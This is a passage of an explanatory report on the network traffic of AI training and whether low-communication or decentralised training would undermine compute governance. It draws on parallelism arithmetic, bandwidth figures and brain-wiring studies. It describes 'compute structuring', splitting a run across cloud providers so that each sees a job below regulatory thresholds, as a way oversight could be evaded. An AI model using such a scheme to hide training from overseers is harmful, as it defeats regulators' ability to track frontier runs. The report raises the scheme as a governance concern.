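# Will communication limits keep frontier AI training concentrated enough to govern?

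## How training uses communication and why oversight relies on large sites

Modern AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to correct the model's errors in predicting a large body of text. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months, and the chips exchange data throughout. Developers have therefore put them close together in very large data centres, which only a few companies can afford.

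That arrangement makes the work fairly easy to oversee. A frontier run (a training run that uses about as much computation as the largest of its time) has needed sites that draw as much electricity as a town and are full of chips that a handful of firms design and make. Compute governance, the oversight of AI through the chips and computation it needs, relies on this concentration. If training needed much less communication, the chips could be further apart, perhaps in many buildings and perhaps with many owners. Whether training can work with less communication depends on what the chips send to each other and why.

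### One training step

A language model reads text as tokens, fragments that average about four characters in English. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, divides a training step into four phases. In the forward pass, the model takes in text and predicts the next token at each position. The loss measures how far these predictions are from the real text. The backward pass then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The gradient is the resulting list of numbers, one per weight. A chip's memory usually has room for only a slice of the batch (the text used in one step), so the chip processes several slices in turn and adds up their gradients. Finally, the update moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step begins from the new weights.

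Training takes many steps, and each one processes a large batch of text. One batch for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would hold about 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, at about 125,000 tokens per copy. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 steps.

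No single chip could train a model with 100 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights alone fill 200 gigabytes, and training needs four to ten times that space, while a good chip has tens or at most hundreds of gigabytes of memory. A single chip would also be too slow. Avesani and colleagues roughly estimate that even a model with 1.3 billion parameters would need more than three years on one chip to train on a trillion tokens. Developers therefore divide the work among many chips, and each way of dividing it creates different traffic between them.

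### Sharing the work among four machines

A model small enough to use as an example has 128 million parameters in 12 layers, the successive stages of calculation that the data passes through. Its batch contains 524,288 tokens, split into 16 slices. These sizes come from Avesani and colleagues, who spread the model over eight chips, but this example uses four machines to simplify the arithmetic.

Under data parallelism, each machine holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes four of the 16 slices. The four machines' gradients differ because they come from different text. For one weight, they might be 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If each machine applied its own gradient, the replicas would drift apart, so the machines first exchange gradients and all apply the average, 0.3. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce. Its payload is one number for every weight in the model, here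 256 megabytes.

The obvious way to do it is for each machine to send its whole gradient to the other three, 768 megabytes apiece. A common method costs half that. The machines form a ring and cut the gradient into four chunks of 64 megabytes. In each round every machine passes one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own figures for that chunk, and after three rounds each machine holds one chunk with all four contributions in it. Three more rounds carry the finished chunks around the ring. Each machine has then sent six chunks, or 384 megabytes. In general, with *p* machines and a gradient of *M* bytes, each machine sends

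2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*

bytes, which stays below twice the gradient however many machines join. The number of rounds, 2(*p* − 1), does keep growing, and every round costs a delay.

In data parallelism, every replica needs enough memory for the whole model. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the plain version soon runs out of memory for very large models, so developers store only a share of the weights and gradients on each device. The fullest form of this splitting raises communication to about 1.5 times the usual amount. A replica can also span many chips, filling a rack or a building, if other methods divide the model among them.

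Those other methods are forms of model parallelism, which divides one model between machines. In pipeline parallelism, the first machine holds layers 1 to 3, the next holds 4 to 6, and so on. Each machine sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the next, and the corresponding gradients return in the backward pass. For every slice of text, the machines send about 50 megabytes forward and 50 back across each of the three boundaries. If they processed only one slice at a time, most machines would sit idle while one worked, so developers use smaller slices and keep several in the pipeline at once. This changes when the data is sent but not the total amount.

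Tensor parallelism cuts inside the layers. Each machine does a quarter of every large matrix multiplication, and none can go on until all four have combined their partial results. In the basic version that takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each over 50 megabytes. With 12 layers and 16 slices it adds up quickly:

| Method | What travels | Exchanges per update | Most that one machine sends per update |
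|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients for the whole model | 1 all-reduce | 0.38 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations and their gradients, between neighbours | 32 across each boundary | 1.6 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results from inside every layer | 768 all-reduces | 58 GB |

Pipeline traffic exceeds data-parallel traffic here only because the model is so small. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, data-parallel traffic is larger, because the gradient grows with the number of weights while the activations grow only with the width of the layers and the amount of text. Tensor parallelism generates the most traffic at any model size.

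Developers combine these methods in large training runs and match each to a suitable link. Tensor parallelism uses the fastest connections, usually within one server, and even the largest language models typically limit it to eight devices, according to *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025). Pipeline and data parallelism span the slower links between servers. Developers can change this arrangement to suit different hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the start-up Pluralis Research, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on chips with slower links than usual within the server. Its developers dropped tensor parallelism altogether and still trained a leading model. The amount of communication that training needs therefore depends partly on the links it was designed for.

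### Bandwidth, latency and the ladder of links

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second. Latency is how long a signal takes to cross the link, however small the message. A company can increase bandwidth by laying more fibre, but latency is harder to reduce because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through glass, and adding fibre doesn't make it travel faster.

A household connection is far slower than the links inside a server. The table gives round figures for the generation of Nvidia's H100 chip and the time each link would need to carry the 384 megabytes that one machine sends in the data-parallel example.

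| Link | Bandwidth | Time for 384 MB | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between chips in a server | 900 GB/s per chip | Under 1 millisecond | Microseconds |
| Between servers in a data centre | Up to 50 GB/s per chip | 8 milliseconds | Microseconds |
| Dedicated fibre between sites | 6,400 GB/s per fibre pair, for the whole site | Under 0.1 millisecond | 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km |
| Business internet connection | 1.25 GB/s | 0.3 seconds | About 100 milliseconds |
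| Home broadband, upload | 0.0075 GB/s | 51 seconds | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds |

Both kinds of link inside the data centre have since quadrupled in speed. For its Rubin generation, NVIDIA lists 3,600 gigabytes per second within a server, and WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a reseller's description, gives the equivalent of 200 between servers, so the link between servers is still about eighteen times slower. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) reports that computing speed per chip rose about 48% a year between 2020 and 2025, while network capacity rises 25 to 32% a year. Each new generation of chips therefore has less bandwidth per operation. The paper is about running models, but its hardware figures apply equally to training.

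Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is the source for the fibre row. A single pair of fibres carries more data per second than the links inside a server, but a whole site shares that pair. Divided among 100,000 chips, its bandwidth comes to 64 megabytes per second each. Companies can lay many pairs, so the bandwidth between two sites depends largely on money. Volunteers on home broadband don't have that option.

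Suppose the four machines stand in a ring of four cities, each 1,000 kilometres from the next, and are linked by fibre with unlimited bandwidth, so that latency is the only communication delay. One data-parallel all-reduce takes six rounds of 5 milliseconds, or 30 milliseconds. At the speed Avesani and colleagues measured on a single chip, the four machines take about 1.25 seconds to compute one update, so this delay hardly matters. Tensor parallelism needs 768 all-reduces per update, one after another, which adds 23 seconds of delay. This is why proposals for training across long distances nearly always begin with data parallelism, which sends one large message and then doesn't use the link for a while.

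Over the public internet, even one synchronisation per step can leave chips idle most of the time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives the example of a batch that takes 4 seconds to process. If each synchronisation takes 1 second, the chips spend 20% of their time waiting. If it takes 60 seconds, as it might over the public internet, they do useful work only 6.25% of the time. Synchronising once every 500 steps would raise that figure above 97%, provided that the replicas still learned properly between synchronisations, as low-communication training assumes.

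Besides slow links, the need for uniform, centrally managed hardware has also kept training in one place. An ordinary training step cannot finish until every machine has finished, so one broken chip stops all the rest. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Avraham and colleagues argue that the standard methods assume fast links, identical chips, and a stable stock of hardware under one operator who can replace a faulty part and restart. Better fibre improves only the links. A company that spreads training across several data centres can still have identical chips and a single operator, while a crowd of volunteers has neither.

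### The premise of compute governance

The standard case for overseeing AI through its hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, universities and other organizations. AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but data and algorithms are easy to copy and skill is hard to measure. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make hardware easier to govern.

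The hardware used for frontier training is detectable. A large training site holds tens of thousands of chips, and a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The halls can cover several football fields, and their builders need permits and a grid connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Hardware is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas a published algorithm cannot be withdrawn. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Hardware is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply chain is also concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography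 machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips.

The report argues that these properties could let governments see who is training what, influence who gets computing power, and enforce rules, which might include compute thresholds (amounts of computation above which a legal duty applies). One of the more speculative proposals would limit chips in hardware to very slow links outside an approved group, while keeping full-speed links inside it. That would work only as long as large-scale training needs fast links, so low-communication training would weaken it.

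The concentration of the supply chain doesn't depend on training in one place, because TSMC makes the chips whether they go to one site or fifty. Kryś and colleagues' slides for their paper therefore seem too sweeping when they list all four properties as conveniences of training in huge individual clusters. A change in the kind of chip could weaken that concentration. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, which keeps the regulated category small, and training on gaming hardware would enlarge it a great deal. In 2024 they considered massively decentralised training on such hardware technically infeasible. By July 2026 Pluralis had trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters mostly on consumer graphics chips, although that is small by current standards.

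Excludability depends on who holds the chips. A company with ten sites can lock out a user as easily as a company with one, but if thousands of people each hold a few chips, somebody would have to persuade or compel each of them to exclude that user. Spreading training across sites reduces quantifiability but doesn't eliminate it. Inspectors can still count the chips at every site, but the count shows how large a training run could be only if they know which chips are working together. They can more or less assume this within a single cluster, but across several sites they need some evidence that the sites belong to the same run.

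Detectability is the property most exposed to a fall in communication needs, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledged. They warned that training methods that need less communication would let a run of a given size fit into several smaller data centres, which are harder to identify as possible training sites. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that computing power is easy to track both in a few massive data centres and in a larger number of still-large ones linked by dedicated fibre, and that tracking becomes a problem only if thousands of small computers on the internet can compete. Which view applies depends on the size of each site. Epoch AI is surely right about a run divided among ten sites of several hundred megawatts each, because all ten would be very conspicuous. The warning from Sastry and colleagues applies once the sites are small enough to pass for ordinary data centres.

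Relying on large sites for oversight has limits. A satellite image of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a model, or which one. Somebody could also put a site underground or inside another industrial facility, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. At the end of 2025, the largest data centres each held less than 2% of the world's capacity, or around 300,000 of the roughly 15.7 million H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100) that Epoch AI counted.

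### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś and colleagues propose separate names for two kinds of training outside a single building that are often confused. Distributed training uses several distant pools of chips under one coordinating organisation, while decentralised training uses hardware that many parties contribute, with no central coordinator. They sort training runs by the number of parties and the number of locations. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had one party and one location. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had one party and several locations. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, had many parties and many locations. They give no example of many parties sharing one location, and mark that category with a question mark.

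Not everyone uses the terms this way. Epoch AI's plan for a single run across 23 sites in the eastern United States has "decentralized" in its title, though in these terms it is distributed training. The distinction matters because different groups do each kind of training for different reasons. Companies spread training across sites mainly because they cannot find enough electricity in one place, while volunteer networks want models that no large company controls.

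The definition of decentralised training combines ownership of the hardware with control of the run, although one can be decentralised without the other. Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol had become fully decentralised by 2025. Pluralis's 2026 run used 330 contributed machines, but a single gatekeeping service decided which of them could join. In this report, decentralised training means that many parties contribute the hardware and no single party owns it, whether or not a company organises the run. If a company does organise it, a regulator can still contact that company.

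This leaves three separate questions: whether a frontier run can spread beyond a single building, whether it can spread beyond a few owners, and whether overseers could still see it if it did either. Answering one does little to settle the others. GPT-4.5's training run spread beyond one building but stayed with one owner. Pluralis's run had hundreds of contributors and was highly visible because it had a public dashboard. A secret underground cluster would have one building and one owner, but overseers would not know about it. Kryś and colleagues worry more about what they call compute structuring, in which a single customer rents modest amounts of computing power from several cloud providers, runs a replica at each, and synchronises them just often enough to train one model. Each provider sees a job too small to fall under any rule, and the providers could discover the larger run only by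 comparing records.

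## What anatomy shows about the cost of wiring in brains

Brains, like AI models, are networks that learn, and most of their tissue is wiring, so anatomy may offer evidence on whether AI training can be spread across distant sites. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to favor ways of learning with little communication, yet brains are still full of dense, short connections. Large-scale learning may therefore need its parts close together. This argument depends on how strongly the cost of wiring has shaped brains, and on whether training hardware resembles a brain in the relevant ways.

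A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them along an axon, which may also branch many times. Signals pass from one neuron's axon to another's dendrites at junctions called synapses. Grey matter contains the cell bodies, the synapses and most of the short fibres. White matter consists of longer axons wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up the signal. The cortex is the folded sheet of grey matter on the outside of the brain.

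### Space, material and time

More than a century ago, the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed that nervous systems obey laws that conserve space, material and time. Oldham, Fulcher and colleagues explain in *Modeling spatial, developmental, physiological, and topological constraints on human brain connectivity* (2022) that the laws of space and material describe a pressure to use little tissue, while the law of time describes a need for fast communication. Wiring economy, the tendency of nervous systems to limit the resources their connections require, covers the first two laws but often conflicts with the third.

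Budd and Kisvárday (2012), in *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, illustrate the conflict between saving wire and sending signals quickly with 80 points that all need a connection to one root. The design that uses the least wire is a branching tree, in which a signal may pass through many other points before it arrives. The fastest design runs a separate wire from the root to every point, which takes far more wire. As they gave speed more weight, the routes became steadily shorter, while the total wire grew slowly at first and then very quickly. A network can therefore become considerably faster by using modestly more wire than the minimum, and they suggest that the cortex does this.

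A cubic millimetre of cortex holds about 100,000 neurons, a billion synapses and 4 kilometres of axon. *Transmitting fibers in the brain*, a report by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, estimates that the whole human brain contains about 850,000 kilometres of fibre. Roughly 80% of that length is in local connections, which average 0.68 millimetres, and the rest is in myelinated fibres that are probably several centimetres long. But white matter makes up about half the human brain, according to *Making BREAD*, a review of what AI might borrow from biology. The long-distance fibres thus take up about half the space with a fifth of the length, so they need much more space per kilometre than local fibres.

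### How much of the cortex is wire

Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002), in *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits*, asked what share of grey matter should be wire for signals to arrive as quickly as possible. Thicker axons conduct faster, but they take up room, which pushes everything else apart and makes every axon longer. Delays are therefore shortest at an intermediate thickness, where the two effects balance.

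The answer follows from a few percentages. Conduction speed grows with the square root of an axon's diameter, so axons that are 1% thicker carry signals about 0.5% faster. At the best diameter, the extra distance exactly cancels this gain, which means that lengths also grow by 0.5%. The tissue as a whole then grows by 1.5%, because volume goes with the cube of length. The wire grows by 2.5%, of which 2% comes from its thicker cross-section and 0.5% from its extra length. Everything else in the tissue keeps its size, so the wire must account for all of the growth. If wire makes up a share φ of the tissue, then

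φ × 2.5% = 1.5%, which gives φ = 3/5.

Chklovskii and colleagues reached the same fraction by asking how to limit the fading of signals in dendrites and how to fit in the most synapses. They then measured it in electron microscope images of 12 samples from three regions of mouse brain, classifying 4,837 outlines as axon, dendrite or something else. Wire took up 59% of the volume in the visual cortex, 62% in the olfactory cortex and 54% in the hippocampus, averaging 58.5%.

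The match is close, but it's weaker evidence of optimisation than it looks. The samples left out cell bodies and blood vessels. Including them gives a wire fraction of anywhere from 50% to 66%, depending on whether they count as wire, and the theory doesn't apply to white matter. Delay also changes little near the optimum. Solving the same equation for axons 20% thinner or thicker than the best gives tissue that is about 47% or 71% wire, yet signals take only 1 to 1.5% longer to arrive, so selection for speed alone would barely favour the optimum. Chklovskii and colleagues allow that evolution may have optimised some other property that happens to produce the same fraction.

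An earlier paper, *Wiring Optimization in the Brain*, explains why a brain might still have trouble going past a wire fraction of 60%. Extra connections take up space, which lengthens the existing wires. Those wires must then become thicker to keep signals on time, which takes up more space. At 60%, this feedback becomes runaway growth, which the paper calls a "wiring catastrophe". Beyond that point, a cortex can add connections only by giving something up, such as speed. Dense local wiring in tissue therefore has a physical limit, whether or not evolution tuned the cortex precisely to it.

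### The energy spent on communication

The human brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, according to the review *Towards principles of brain network organization and function* (2024). In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021), William Levy and Victoria Calvert calculated that the cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and about 3.5 watts for communication. They counted combining a neuron's inputs as computation, and sending electrical pulses along axons and releasing chemical transmitters as communication.

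The ratio depends on that division, and counting transmitter release as computation would lower it. The ratio also doesn't measure the energy used per centimetre of wiring. *Making BREAD* points out that white matter, which carries the long-distance signals, uses less energy than grey matter because its axons have few of the channels through which charged particles leak. The brain's long fibres mainly take up space, while its dense local activity mainly uses energy.

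Computer chips show a similar imbalance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a paper on brain-inspired neural networks, cites figures of 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. The data travels a few centimetres at most. Engineers had already measured that moving data takes more energy than calculating with it, so on this point the evidence from brains mostly confirms what they knew.

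### Whether the parts lie where wiring is shortest

If the brain's layout had been determined by the need to minimize wire length, moving any part while keeping its connections would increase the total. Chip designers face the same problem of minimizing wire when they place components on a circuit. Cherniak, Mokhtarzada and colleagues (2002), in *Global Optimization of Cerebral Cortex Layout*, tested the prediction first on the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose roughly 300 neurons lie in clusters called ganglia. A computer can try all of the roughly 40 million ways to arrange eleven ganglia in eleven places, and the worm's actual layout used the least wire.

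Researchers had no reliable connection lengths for mammals, so they counted how often two connected areas of cortex did not share a border. Among the possible layouts of 17 visual areas in the macaque monkey, fewer than one in a million scored better than the real one. For 39 areas of cat cortex, they drew three random samples of 100 billion layouts each and found none better than the real one. The cortex also scored better on this measure than a computer chip, but worse than the flow of goods between American states.

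These rankings are less conclusive than they sound. Thirty-nine areas have about 10<sup>46</sup> possible layouts, so a search of 300 billion that finds nothing better could still leave some 10<sup>34</sup> better ones. Cherniak and colleagues wrote a simple search program that quickly found some. Counting borders is also a poor substitute for measuring wire. Across 100,000 random layouts of the worm's ganglia, the border count explained only about 5% of the variation in wire length, although the very best layouts on one measure were also very good on the other.

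Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, used actual coordinates and many more parts. Their program swapped parts three at a time to search for arrangements with less total wire, and in every network it found one that used much less.

| Network | Parts moved | Connections | Wire saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque cortex | 95 areas | 2,402 | 32% |
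| Whole worm | 277 neurons | 2,105 | 48% |
| Front ganglia of the worm | 131 neurons | 764 | 49% |

Some of the macaque saving is unrealistic, because the program could swap a tiny area with one more than twenty times its size. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed only swaps between areas of nearly equal size, which ruled out 96% of possible swaps, the saving fell to 12.5%, still a lot for a layout that is supposed to be optimal. Of all possible swaps of two areas in the macaque cortex, 29% shortened the wiring on their own.

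Another study of the worm from the same year, *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function* (Chen, Hall and Chklovskii, 2006), calculated the best positions for 279 neurons and found that most were close to their real ones. This result and Kaiser and Hilgetag's are easier to reconcile than they seem, partly because the two studies minimised different quantities. According to *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network*, Chen, Hall and Chklovskii got their best match by minimising squared distance along the worm's body, whereas Kaiser and Hilgetag minimised plain distance in two dimensions. A layout can also have most neurons in about the right place and still waste a lot of wire on a few long connections. Chen, Hall and Chklovskii did find some neurons far from their best positions, and suggested that the way axons find their route during growth was partly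 responsible.

Cherniak and colleagues had predicted that the cortex would look better optimised as researchers included more of it. Kaiser and Hilgetag found the opposite when they tested 95 areas, although they measured length, whereas Cherniak's group had counted borders. Kaiser and Hilgetag's result seems the more reliable guide to total wiring, because they measured distances directly and covered far more of the brain.

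### What the extra wire is for

Long connections explain most of the excess. More than 10% of the macaque's connections span over 40 millimetres, in a cortex where the most distant areas are 69 millimetres apart. Kaiser and Hilgetag tested what these connections contribute by leaving every area in place and rewiring the network so that areas connected mainly to their neighbours. This saved up to 90% of the wire, but signals had to pass through more areas. The real macaque's direct links between the back and front of the brain became chains of short connections.

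Raj and Chen (2011), in *The Wiring Economy Principle*, found a similar pattern in brain scans of 14 people. The human network used much less wire than almost any random network with the same number and strength of connections. Their algorithms could still find networks that used even less wire, mostly by removing links between the two hemispheres, but the paths through these networks were much longer, and many of the networks split into separate pieces.

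They also ran the test in reverse, keeping the connections fixed and letting the regions move. From random starting positions, the arrangement that needed the least wiring looked much like a real brain. When they first rewired 5% of the connections at random, the likeness disappeared. Minimizing wiring therefore seems to explain where the regions lie, given their connections, much better than why the brain has those connections.

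Edward Bullmore and Olaf Sporns gave this view its best-known form in *The economy of brain network organization* (2012). They proposed that brain networks trade the cost of wiring against the efficiency of communication, which researchers usually measure by the number of steps between regions. In *Features of spatial and functional segregation and integration of the primate connectome* (2017), Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the macaque network from this principle. They fixed each area's position and number of connections, then used a program to choose which areas to connect. Minimising wiring alone reproduced 61% of the real connections, minimising steps alone reproduced 45%, and the best combination of the two reproduced 67%.

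Most of that success comes from wiring cost, and some of it from giving the program the number of connections each area had. Adding efficiency mainly improved the prediction of long links. The real network had even more long links than the best mixture of cost and efficiency predicted, and they clustered in a few areas that connect separate functions, so they seem to have some benefit besides short paths. *Trade-offs among cost, integration, and segregation in the human connectome* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a better match to the human network when the model also rewards modules, which are groups of regions with dense connections inside and few outside.

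Long connections may also have needed less wiring to form than their adult length suggests, because many form before birth, when the brain is much smaller. Oldham and colleagues compared fetal and adult brains and found that at 38 weeks of pregnancy the greatest distance between regions was 41% shorter than in adults. Models that allowed for this growth did better, but all the models they tried still reproduced the brain's spatial layout poorly. The human studies are also limited because scans of living people measure connections only indirectly, as Haber, Liu and colleagues discuss in *Prefrontal connectomics* (2021). Tracing individual axons is much more reliable, but researchers can do that only in animals.

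### Length, volume or surface area

Most of these studies measure a connection by its length, although a thick bundle of fibres uses more tissue than a thin one. *Connectivity optimization and the positioning of cortical areas* (2003) used the volume of the axons instead and reported that the real arrangement of areas minimised it. Kaiser and Hilgetag found the opposite when they roughly estimated volume for 18 areas at the front of the macaque brain. Their program could reduce the volume there by 16% and the length by 10%.

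More recent work suggests that surface area may matter more than length, at least for the shape of individual fibres. Xiangyi Meng, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues (2026), in *Surface optimization governs the local design of physical networks*, examined how neurons, blood vessels and plants branch. If these networks minimised length, their branches would divide in two at predictable angles. Real ones often divide in three, or send out side branches at right angles, and minimising surface area predicts both. This is plausible for a neuron, which has to build and maintain the membrane around its fibres. The finding concerns single branching points, so it doesn't settle the dispute over where whole brain areas lie, but it shows that a network that looks wasteful when judged by length can be economical in surface area.

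### Why larger brains need proportionally more wire

*A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter of cerebral cortex* (Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski, 2000) compared 59 mammal species, from shrews to elephants. White matter volume rose as grey matter volume to the power 1.23, so a species with ten times as much grey matter has about 17 times as much white matter.

Distance alone can produce this scaling. If every square millimetre of cortex sends out the same total cross-section of long fibres in every species, the total cross-section grows in proportion to cortical area. The cortex thickens only slightly in larger brains, so its area grows roughly as grey matter volume to the power 0.9. The fibres also have to cross a larger brain, so their length grows as the cube root of the volume, a power of 0.33. White matter volume is cross-section times length, so it grows roughly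 as grey matter volume to the power 0.9 + 0.33 = 1.23. In this account, the additional white matter only maintains the same connections over longer distances, and no part of the cortex becomes better connected.

Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain, and axons are very slow compared with electronic links. The corpus callosum, the main connection between the hemispheres, has fibres about 10 centimetres long. A thin myelinated fibre might conduct at 5 metres per second, so a signal takes about 20 milliseconds to cross. James Ringo and colleagues (1994) conjectured in *Time is of the essence* that this delay is why the hemispheres specialise. A task that needs many quick exchanges works better if all its parts are on the same side, so larger brains should tend to keep such tasks within one hemisphere and send only the results across.

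This explanation for specialisation remains a conjecture, since there could be other causes. Thicker fibres would reduce the delay but take up more space. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size* reaches a similar conclusion about delays from a different starting point, and argues that brains probably give up some computing power to limit their size and energy use.

### Rent's rule

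Engineers have a formula for the number of connections that a part of a circuit needs with the rest. E. F. Rent, an engineer at IBM, noticed the pattern in computer circuits around 1960. Rent's rule is

C = kN<sup>p</sup>

where N is the number of elements in a module, C is the number of connections that leave it, k is the number of connections that a single element has, and p is an exponent between 0 and 1. A high exponent means that a module's need for outside connections grows almost as fast as the module.

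Suppose that p is 0.75 and each element has 4 connections. Each row below describes a module with 16 times as many elements as the last. It has 8 times as many outside connections, because 16<sup>0.75</sup> is 8, so it has half as many per element.

| Elements in the module | Outside connections | Per element |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 32 | 2 |
| 256 | 256 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 0.5 |

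If every element connected only to its nearest neighbours in a three-dimensional block, the number of connections leaving a module would grow with its surface area, which gives an exponent of two-thirds. On a flat sheet, the exponent would be a half. A higher exponent in either case means that some connections must reach beyond nearest neighbours.

*Efficient physical embedding of topologically complex information processing networks in brains and computer circuits* (Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues, 2010) measured the Rent exponent in the worm's nervous system, in human brain networks derived from scans, and in a computer chip. One method was to place boxes of different sizes at random over each network, then count the elements inside each box and the connections that crossed its edge. All the networks followed Rent's rule, with exponents very roughly between 0.7 and 0.9. The paper also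 found that the human exponent could account for the growth of white matter across mammals. None of the networks had the least possible wiring, and the paper concluded that the extra wire in both brains and chips allows more complex connections.

Rent's rule is the strongest link between brains and computing hardware, because the same measurement applies to both. Larger modules need fewer outside connections per element, which is some reason to make modules large and keep their parts together. But the total number of outside connections still grows quite steeply with module size, so a company that split a brain-like network between larger sites would need more communication capacity between them.

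### From brains to training hardware

The lessons people have drawn for AI from brain wiring have mostly concerned chips and model design. *Making BREAD* argues that hardware and software could both save energy by keeping most connections local and a few long. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes artificial neurons that process their inputs more, so they have less to send. AI Impacts asked what the brain's wiring implies for the communication needs of AI hardware, and concluded that its estimates alone could not settle the question because the answer depends on the type of hardware. Nobody seems to have published an argument that applies lessons from brain wiring to training across distant sites.

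Such an argument would be strongest for model parallelism. A brain, like a model divided between machines, holds one set of connections, and its regions pass signals to each other much as machines pass activations. Tensor parallelism, which splits the model inside its layers, resembles spreading one tightly connected patch of cortex over a wide area. In the example of four machines in four cities, each exchange took 30 milliseconds to travel around the ring, but the machines had less than 2 milliseconds of computing to do between exchanges. Ringo's reasoning that work needing constant exchanges belongs in one place applies directly here.

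Even here, the brain isn't clear evidence that learning needs enormous bandwidth. AI Impacts estimates that the corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres. If each fibre carries about one pulse per second and each pulse conveys a few bits, the hemispheres exchange roughly a gigabit per second. That guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It is about a tenth of the capacity of a fast business internet connection, and the 20-millisecond delay between the hemispheres is the time light takes to cross 4,000 kilometres of fibre. By these figures, the two halves of a very capable learning system work together over a link that the public internet could match.

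A developer couldn't simply copy this arrangement. A brain handles one stream of experience in real time, while a training run processes trillions of tokens in weeks, and the traffic between the parts of a divided model grows with the amount of text. The layers of current models also have dense internal connections, unlike the brain's sparse long-distance links. The comparison does suggest that a model built from modules with few connections between them might be easier to divide, which is a reason to test such designs. Experiments on pipeline parallelism over slow links are also relevant.

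The analogy fails for data parallelism, because nothing in a brain corresponds to replicas that average what they have learned. The two hemispheres look like copies, but each has its own synapses and specialities, and the corpus callosum carries signals between them rather than synapse strengths to be averaged.

The traffic between replicas also grows differently from the traffic between parts of a brain. Suppose each of the four cities has 16 replicas instead of one. The replicas in a city can average their gradients locally and then send a single averaged gradient around the ring. Each city still sends 384 megabytes per update, though a larger model would have a larger gradient to send. In terms of Rent's rule, the exponent for adding replicas is zero, whereas a brain-like module that grew 16 times larger would need 8 times as many outside connections. Brain anatomy therefore gives no reason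 to expect that this kind of training must stay in one building.

Animals also have to act in real time. One that takes an extra second to recognise a predator may not survive, however much it might eventually learn. A training run needs to finish within months, but nobody is waiting for the result of an individual step. Training can therefore tolerate delays that an animal could not, as long as the chips have other work to do in the meantime. In the four-city example, the delay hardly slowed data-parallel training.

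Distance also constrains brains and data centres differently. Most long connections in a brain need their own fibres, and longer fibres take up more room in the skull and use more energy throughout the animal's life. Data centres can send many separate messages through the same cable, and the cable takes no space away from the chips, so the main cost of distance is money.

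## What calculation says about the bandwidth a frontier run needs

If distance between data centres mainly costs money, a short calculation can show how much. The time that replicas spend on one exchange of updates is

synchronisation time = data sent ÷ bandwidth + latency

Latency here means the total delay over all the rounds of an all-reduce. If the machines in the four-city example used business internet connections instead of dedicated fibre, each would send its 384 megabytes in 0.3 seconds, and six rounds at about 100 milliseconds each would add 0.6 seconds. The machines compute for 1.25 seconds per update, so waiting for every exchange would make training about 70% slower, compared with just over 2% on dedicated fibre.

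These are upper limits, because machines can start sending the gradients for the last layers while still computing those for the earlier ones.

### Why replicas must exchange updates so often

A developer could make exchanges rarer by using a larger batch, so that more text is processed between them. A gradient estimates, from a sample of text, the change that would improve the model on all text. A larger sample makes the estimate more accurate, but once it is accurate enough, extra text adds very little. The batch size at which returns start to diminish sharply is called the critical batch size.

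Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe this with a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. If a step with an unlimited batch would lower the loss by ΔL<sub>max</sub>, a step with a batch of b tokens lowers it by

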